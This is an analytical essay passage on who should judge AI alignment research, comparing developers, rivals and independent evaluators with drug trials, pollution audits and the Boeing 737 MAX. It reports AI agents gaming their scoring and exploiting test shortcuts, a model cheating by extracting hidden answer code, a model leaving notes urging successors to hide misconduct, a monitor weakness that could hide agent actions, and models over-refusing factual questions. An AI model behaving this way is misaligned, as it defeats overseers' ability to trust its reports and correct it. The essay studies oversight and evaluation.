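Anthropic's earlier study, from April 2026, had looser rules. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the technical account of the nine copies of Claude mentioned at the start. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Researchers study it as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The agents tried to raise a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

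PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the strong student does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

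The agents' near-complete success on that measure did not fully carry over to other settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. In the production test mentioned earlier, one of the stronger ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4.

The authors suspect that they adapted the idea badly and that the idea itself may be sound. They may be right, but a developer can offer this explanation for almost any failed transfer. A standard should therefore treat the method as unproven at that scale until a better adaptation passes.

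The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could gradually optimise against the test. They also found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. None of the authors had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the authors patched the environment. Capping submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

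Some methods that relied on shortcuts even passed tests on data chosen to differ from the training data, presumably because the same patterns appeared in both. A hidden test is therefore not enough if it has the same flaws as the visible ones. Wen and colleagues recommend checking ideas on entirely new datasets.

By August, about four months later, a team that included two of the same researchers (Chen and colleagues) had a much tighter procedure. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, a monitor read the code first, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data.

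### Evidence about the company as a whole

Developers also have to make broader judgements, under much looser rules. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, which its safety policy treated as a threshold for stronger precautions. According to the model's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model, Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the automated tests of this to be useful. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a full replacement within three months.

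The survey was about capability, so it is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would judge alignment research, but it shows what a developer may do when its tests stop being informative. The staff used the model every day, and few outsiders could have known it as well. However, sixteen colleagues are likely to share assumptions, and they work for the company that wanted to release the model.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks how far AI has automated the company's research and development, has a similar problem. Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, and they may all err in the same direction.

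At OpenAI, people still assess research results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's figures suggest that they are closely involved. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. As agents need less help, people will have fewer of these chances unless the company adds deliberate checks.

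In September 2026 OpenAI also published a post on safety cases for frontier training. Developers have to make a safety case for training before the model is finished, so much of the evidence must come from smaller or earlier models. The agents' deception method could be part of that evidence, but the researchers tested it only on a 9-billion-parameter model, 4.5 times larger than the original. Somebody would have to judge whether the result holds for a frontier model.

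Failing a standard can also have narrower consequences than it seems, because a developer that stops work on one model may do more research on its others. After tests in August suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have advanced cyber capabilities, the company restricted work on it. Help Net Security reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the drop.

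### The case for developers

Developers have advantages as judges. Only Anthropic, or someone it gave access, could have tested an agent's work on an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can also better afford large experiments. A university could afford the 75 GPU-hours needed to train 150 methods for half an hour each, but in the week-long runs on larger models, twelve agents had eight GPUs each, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per run.

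Developers also have the records of the research, while someone who reads a finished paper mostly sees the method that won. Chen and colleagues found the cheating because they could search the full history of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning.

Much of the expertise is also inside these companies. The people who watch agents every day can change a test within days of seeing it fail, and a committee that met twice a year would struggle to keep up. For the runs on larger models, the team added limits on incoherent answers, signs that the model recognised the test, refusals of harmless requests, and worse results on any one of the ten failures. Each limit blocks one way a model could score well without becoming safer.

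These are strong reasons for developers to design tests and run them first, but weaker reasons to give developers the final say. A company can share its records and give outsiders access to its models and computers, although its expertise is harder to transfer. A developer that can tighten a test within days can also loosen it that quickly.

Some of the most important choices also don't require these advantages. Anyone who has the published figures and knows basic statistics could argue for a stricter capability check. Deciding how much worse a model may become at following instructions in exchange for being more honest is partly a question of priorities, and a developer's researchers have no special authority on that.

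## Do conflicts of interest disqualify developers?

Developers also have a financial stake in these decisions. Accepting a result may let a developer train or release a model sooner, and if the result is wrong, people outside the company may suffer much of the harm. This conflict of interest doesn't make a developer's research false, and keeping developers out of alignment research would waste a great deal of expertise. But a developer acting alone will probably accept weaker evidence than the public would want.

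### How much risk is worth accepting?

Suppose a research result has a probability p of being faulty. Accepting a sound result brings a gain B, accepting a faulty one brings a loss L, and rejecting the result brings neither. The average payoff from accepting is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when:

p < B / (B + L)

If a developer gains 1 unit from a sound result and loses 20 from a faulty one, the highest risk of error worth accepting for the developer is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Society may lose far more from a faulty result, because the harm can reach people with no connection to the company. If society also gains 1 unit from a sound result but loses 1,000 from a faulty one, its limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

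In the earlier example, the risk was still about 2.5% after ten studies with a possible shared flaw had passed. If a developer accepts this evidence, it gains about 0.5 units on average, while society loses about 24. The values of B and L are invented, but the two sides can disagree about whether to accept the evidence without anyone lying or making a mistake. Both could agree that the risk is 2.5%, so more honest or more skilful researchers would not resolve the disagreement.

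Society might gain more than the developer does, since users also benefit from a good model. If the loss is 1,000 units, society would have to gain about 26 units for a 2.5% risk to be worthwhile. That is possible for a model that speeds up medical research. But if the alternative is to wait six months for better evidence, accepting now gains only the value of having the model for those six months.

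The size of the conflict also depends on how the developer plans to use the result. If it only wants to try the deception method in another small experiment, a faulty result wastes some computing time and harms nobody else, so the two limits are nearly the same. They differ widely when the developer cites the result as grounds for releasing a model.

A commercial interest can also affect the estimate of p. The 2.5% depends on a guess that the ten studies have a 10% chance of sharing a flaw. With the same ten passes, the developer stays within its own limit if it estimates that chance at below about 20%, but an assessor would have to estimate it at below about 0.3% to stay within society's limit. Without a good estimate, someone who hopes to accept the result can sincerely choose a convenient figure.

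### Why the choice involves values

The philosopher Dung makes a more general version of this argument in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript that has not yet been peer reviewed. He starts from Heather Douglas's work on "inductive risk". Any conclusion drawn from evidence may be wrong, and a researcher's choice of method can make false alarms or missed dangers more likely. Researchers therefore have to consider which mistake would do more harm. Dung thinks this applies especially strongly to alignment research, where uncertainty is high and results influence which models companies release.

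He also argues that the word "aligned" mixes facts with values. Researchers often train models to give answers that people rate as helpful, but a long, nuanced answer may be more helpful than a busy user thinks. Someone who thinks so could conclude from the same data that the training worked less well.

Researchers could try to keep values out of their results by stating them conditionally, for example by claiming only that a method makes a model more helpful if "helpful" means whatever the raters approve. Dung replies that researchers rarely do this. None of the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies he cites labels an assumption as ethical or normative, though he accepts that only a full review could establish how common this is. The conditional approach looks more promising for an acceptance standard than for a research paper, because the writer of a standard can state the assumed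 gains and losses in advance, although someone must still choose them.

Dung wants researchers to open these choices to critics outside the field. He suggests, for example, a citizens' panel, in which a representative group of the public hears from experts and then deliberates. He also asks for more public funding, so that people without strong commercial interests can do more of the research. But he wants companies to keep doing it too, partly because they might otherwise spend the money on making models more capable.

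Dung worries that companies might engage in "alignment washing", doing alignment research for their public image while avoiding any approach that would hurt their business. He gives good reasons to expect this temptation but does not measure how often companies give in to it. There is better evidence from other industries on how much commercial interests distort judgement.

### Drug companies and their own trials

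Drug companies often fund the trials that influence whether doctors prescribe their products. Their incentive closely resembles that of a developer testing its own safety method. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Together, they covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

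Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first difference and low for the second.

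Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies might mainly fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. The reviewers still conclude that there is an industry bias that standard checks for bias cannot explain. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received the drug). However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies.

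A standard-setter should take this finding seriously. According to Medical Xpress's (2017) account of the review, a sponsor can influence a trial through the question it asks, how it analyses the data or which results it publishes. An alignment researcher has similar freedom in choosing benchmarks and deciding how much loss of general ability to tolerate. Even if a result meets every requirement on a checklist, it could be favourable because of choices the checklist left to the researcher.

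The comparison with drug trials is weaker for a developer's internal decisions. A company publishes a drug trial partly to persuade doctors, while a developer choosing a training method also needs to know whether it works. The bias is therefore probably smaller when a team decides what to try next than when the company presents the result to a regulator or the public.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

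In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year, and they normally choose and pay their own auditors. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of changing the auditors' incentives.

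Working with the state regulator, they randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was usually too little to cover a proper audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
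- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just inside it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such a report. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

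This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the drug studies provide, because the plants that changed systems were chosen at random. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

The experiment concerned outside auditors, so it applies most directly to independent evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes their potential conflicts of interest. Applying the experiment to developers is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a developer that judges its own research has the same interest in the outcome as a polluting plant has in its audit, and there is no separate auditor.

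Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI safety research. A second team can check an auditor's result by measuring a plant's emissions again, and it could similarly rerun a random fifth of an AI agent's experiments. But the team has nothing comparable to measure when the question is whether a method will still work on a much more capable model.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation has let a company's own employees formally judge its work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the certification of new aircraft to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet the agency's requirements, according to AirInsight.

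The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

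One of the withheld facts concerned MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if it activated by mistake. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the situation "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

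A developer could show an outside assessor only the deception method's benchmark scores, and the assessor would not know that the method did much worse in a later audit. An acceptance standard should therefore require developers to share unfavourable results with assessors, including failed attempts.

Boeing's case shows in detail how a conflict of interest can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. Investigators chose it because two aircraft had crashed, and a fair estimate would also count the delegated certifications that went well. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it may also reflect one party's view. The FAA was also at fault, which shows that outsiders with formal authority can still give way to the company they oversee. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the report as quoted in Axios' *House report says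 errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

### What developers stand to lose

Developers can reasonably reply that failures hurt them too. A model that deceives its users could drive away a developer's customers, and a serious accident could end the company. Boeing also had a great deal to lose. The crashes led to the grounding of its best-selling jet and cost it billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, perhaps because a company responds to the risk it perceives, which may be much lower than the real one.

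Still, potential losses can change a decision. The table keeps the developer's gain at 1 and increases the loss it would bear from a faulty result.

| Developer's loss | Highest risk it would accept | Its decision at a 2.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | Accept |
| 40 | 2.4% | Reject |
| 100 | 1.0% | Reject |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Reject |

The developer would reject the 2.5% risk if its loss doubled, even though it would still bear only a small part of society's loss. A developer can therefore make the right decision in a particular case without its interests exactly matching society's. It would reject a 0.5% risk, though, only if its loss were at least about 200 times its gain.

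This reply works best for failures that a company could survive and pay for. In a catastrophe, a company can lose everything and still bear only a small part of the harm. Competition also encourages developers to accept more risk. If fear of falling behind a rival doubles the gain from accepting a result, a developer with a loss of 20 will tolerate a risk of about 9%.

### Staff who care about safety

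Dung points out that many people became alignment researchers because they worry about what AI might do. Their concerns can affect what a company does. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described OpenAI as rethinking a range of safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others.

Some Boeing employees were worried too. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the committee's findings, an authorised representative raised concerns within the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes. The Gujarat audit firms are further evidence that good character is not enough, since the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed. Duflo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once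 they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Caring about safety could even make some researchers more willing to accept a result. If they believe their company is more careful than its rivals, they may see staying ahead as a safety benefit in itself, which raises B in the formula. People outside the company may reasonably disagree with that view of it, but they would have no say in the decision.

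Conscientious staff are a better safeguard if they can take a disagreement outside the company. A standard could require the developer to send any written dissent to the outside assessor along with the result. It could also bar people from judging a result if its failure would make them miss a deadline.

### Disclosure and liability

Publishing the evidence lets outsiders apply their own risk limit. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take misaligned actions that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report in October 2025 with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers could compare three assessments of the same risk.

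Under voluntary disclosure, the company chooses what to reveal. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently sought strict control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but outsiders may need the same information to judge a risk.

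Drug trials also give some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough on its own. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Of the trials with a full protocol available, 89.7% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 84.0% of those without one. Only 50 trials had no full protocol available, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that publishing the protocol made results less favourable.

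Funding had a clearer association with the results. The results favored the product in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80.1% of those with mixed funding. This is a correlation, and companies may keep the most promising drugs for trials they fund alone. But it is consistent with the idea that involving people with other interests reduces bias more than asking a company to publish its plans.

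Liability works differently because it makes the developer pay for more of the harm. California has already sued OpenAI over its safety record. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If courts regularly made developers compensate victims, the developer's loss in the formula would rise and its risk limit would fall.

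That could easily double a loss of 20, but probably not raise it to 1,000. A court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. The court would also have to connect the harm to the developer's decision, which might be difficult if the decision relied on hundreds of AI-written studies. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it protects people only if developers take the threat of being sued seriously beforehand.

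### Can rivals check each other?

A competitor has the expertise to find problems and no reason to hide them. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings that August. Their conclusions were not especially self-serving. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, or better. It raised more concern about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated with harmful requests in simulated settings.

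OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when users tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and on tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI also valued Anthropic's tests of less conventional situations, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. A rival's tests can therefore cover situations that a developer's own tests miss.

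The exercise had several limits. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that required the models' private reasoning. They had also built their software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of the transcripts. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to avoid major misunderstandings. More importantly, they tested models that were already on the market, so no release depended on the outcome. The Anthropic team expected closely coordinated exercises like this to remain "a small part" of its safety evaluations.

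Cooperation between competitors can also break down. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described talks between the two companies about a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contracts stage. The accounts conflict on whether the talks were continuing, but neither describes a completed agreement.

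Both the 2025 exercise and the proposed agreement concern finished models rather than research results. A developer cannot learn from tests of a released model whether the deception method will work on its next model. It might be more useful for a rival to try the method on one of its own large models and report what happened. Few other organisations could afford that experiment, and neither company would have to give the other access to an unreleased model. But the first developer would have to share the method, and it might refuse if it saw the method as a commercial advantage.

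Rival companies would be better suited to assessing a single result than to writing a standard. A company may gain when a competitor's method fails, so it has a reason to test that method hard. But a stricter threshold would slow both companies down, so if they wrote it together, both would have a reason to keep it low.

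## Can independent evaluators set the standard?

Independent evaluators have no frontier models to release, so they avoid the conflict of interest that developers and their rivals share. METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations have tested developers' models for years, and in 2026 a few of them began to work inside developers. But they have far more experience testing models than judging alignment research. They also need a developer's permission to see almost anything that matters, so they would struggle to hold a developer to a standard it disliked.

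OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, an organisation uses its own methods to test a model for a risk such as scheming. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI reached a conclusion. In the third kind, specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and score how useful it was.

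Methodology review comes closest to judging research. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone could download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. OpenAI ran that training itself, because few organisations other than the largest developers could have. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. An acceptance standard could usefully require a written response like this. However, OpenAI chose the question, ran the experiments and decided which criticisms to accept.

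### Applying a test and writing one

An evaluator can check whether a developer ran a test properly by repeating it, but usually has to write another test to find out whether the developer chose the right one. For the deception method, the evaluator would repeat the training and count false answers on the developer's held-out test. It might then write a new test using situations that the developer never considered, such as ones in which the model misleads people by leaving something out.

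Whoever writes a test also decides how to score it, and the scoring can affect the result more than the model's behaviour does. In June 2026 METR reported on its attempt to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with 50% success, measured by the time the task takes a human. The model cheated unusually often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure (its normal rule), 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

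METR wrote that test but took the threshold from OpenAI. It concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. An evaluator can therefore fully control its test and still apply the developer's standard.

Apollo Research tested the same model for deception, sabotage and scheming. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. This finding is useful, but it is relative. If every new model only has to be about as safe as the last one, the standard is adequate only if the earlier models were safe enough, and small increases in risk could add up unnoticed.

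### What a confidentiality agreement allows

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and its report states that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR understood informally that these teams would check for confidential information and not interfere with its judgements about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

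There is no reason to doubt METR's account of what happened, but a reader of a favourable report cannot tell whether the evaluator had nothing worse to report or was not permitted to report it. An informal understanding also offers little protection in the most important case, when a finding could delay an expensive release.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how broad these rights can be. They require an assessor to get written approval before publishing its research. They also define "confidential information" to include the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. Under such a contract, an assessor might need permission to explain why its report was incomplete.

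METR's report also gives a reason that testing a finished model may stop being enough. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared cases of bad behaviour, because a company that catches minor misconduct would probably catch worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. Without deep access to the company's internal systems, an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the model has improved or is hiding its misconduct.

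### What evaluators need to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three things an evaluator may lack: access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the calculations inside the model. White-box access adds the rest and lets evaluators train the model further. A lack of time can be just as restrictive, and Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

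The paper is about tests for dangerous capabilities, but its distinctions also apply to the deception method. An evaluator with black-box access could check whether the finished model lies. It would need to train a model itself to check that the method caused the improvement, and to have the training data to confirm that the model had not practised on the test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about tests of whether models resist being shut down. He explains in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only someone with the training data can tell whether a developer trained its model to do well on them.

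Wider access makes leaks more likely and takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage both problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, escorts and supervised reading rooms.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has access to some of its internal systems, records or staff. METR and Redwood Research tried this at OpenAI before anyone made a public pledge about it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a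 broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge and promised "employee-like access".

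Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds.

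On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter does not rule out payment by the developer, so Anthropic's funding of Accenture could be compatible with it. Whether Accenture qualifies depends largely on what else it buys from Anthropic or sells with it, and any large consulting company would find it difficult to have no other significant business with a developer.

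The dispute over publication followed in October, as evaluators negotiated over who would control their reports. By then the letter had more than 200 signatures. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. For new ones, it reserved the right to approve reports until the two sides had established a working relationship. This is understandable as a security measure, but it means a new evaluator must gain the trust of the company it is judging before it can publish without approval. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

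Both companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks but make it harder to compare how strictly two developers judge similar evidence.

In the autumn OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers have said OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, and nobody could tell him why they had to negotiate after Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been the evaluators' technical contact, called the pledge "an awkward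 overpromise", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

The public accounts do not establish whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A standard that relies on staff to explain failed experiments should therefore spell out what they may share.

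### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that developers signed in September. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, which Zvi quotes at length, and on the evaluators' descriptions of themselves.

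| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Four claims about whether models subvert human control | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Models' internal workings during training |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
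| Duration | Four months, with six people | A first phase limited to one run | Six weeks from early December | A continuing collaboration |
| Publication | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | One report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Selected findings as the work progresses |
| Who set the scope | Agreed with OpenAI, which limits the models and periods covered | Narrower than METR's own proposal, but METR sets priorities within the run | Agreed with OpenAI, which decides on requests for more access | Agreed with OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience |

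METR has a fair amount of freedom within narrow limits. It can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed and can change its approach as it learns more. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive." Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

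Goodfire's work is useful but closer to technical support than assessment. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's staff will use the findings to make improvements. Zvi compares it to contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

### Transluce and the quality of the tests

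Of the four agreements, Transluce's is the most directly relevant to acceptance standards, because Transluce will judge OpenAI's tests rather than its models. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

A review of this kind could affect many research results at once. If OpenAI's deception tests caught only crude lies, every training method accepted because it passed them would lose some of its support. A few weeks spent reviewing the tests that many studies share may therefore be worth more than the same time spent repeating experiments.

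In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually open about the terms. Its team will see raw reasoning from a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of its own tests on them. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each embedded person. Transluce can ask for more access and, if OpenAI refuses, can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

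Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters a great deal for alignment research, because a developer decides whether to rely on a new method while the model the method is meant for is still unreleased. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management can read everything, but the public would see much less at the time of the decision.

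OpenAI also chooses which evaluations Transluce sees, and those evaluations are only part of how it judges alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. A test that looks weak alone might be adequate alongside the others, and several good tests might still miss some risks. Six weeks is probably enough to find serious faults in individual tests but not to judge the whole system. The two organisations hope to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027 that covers how evaluation results influence release decisions. That would bring Transluce much closer to examining OpenAI's actual acceptance standard.

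### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will investigate whether models covertly undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. This is a particular concern when AI agents do alignment research, because an agent that designs a training method may be working on its own successor. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, the model began to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users.

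Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect it.

The fourth claim determines how much evidence for the third is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model attempts subversion during internal use, and that Apollo searches the records and finds nothing. If the records would reveal such an attempt with probability d, and false alarms never happen, the remaining chance is:

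0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

With d at 90%, the chance falls to about 2.4%. With d at 50%, it is 11%, and with d at 10%, it is 18%, so the clean record has barely changed it. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessor should estimate how good the monitoring is before being reassured by an absence of incidents.

These claims resemble the upper levels of a safety case more than a single research result. They would make a good template for a standard, but they lack thresholds. "Strong" tests could mean a week of attempts or a year, and a standard would have to specify whether one ambiguous incident in a million conversations counts against the third claim. Unless Apollo and OpenAI settle such questions beforehand, Apollo will have to settle them as it writes its conclusions, in effect setting a standard for its own report only.

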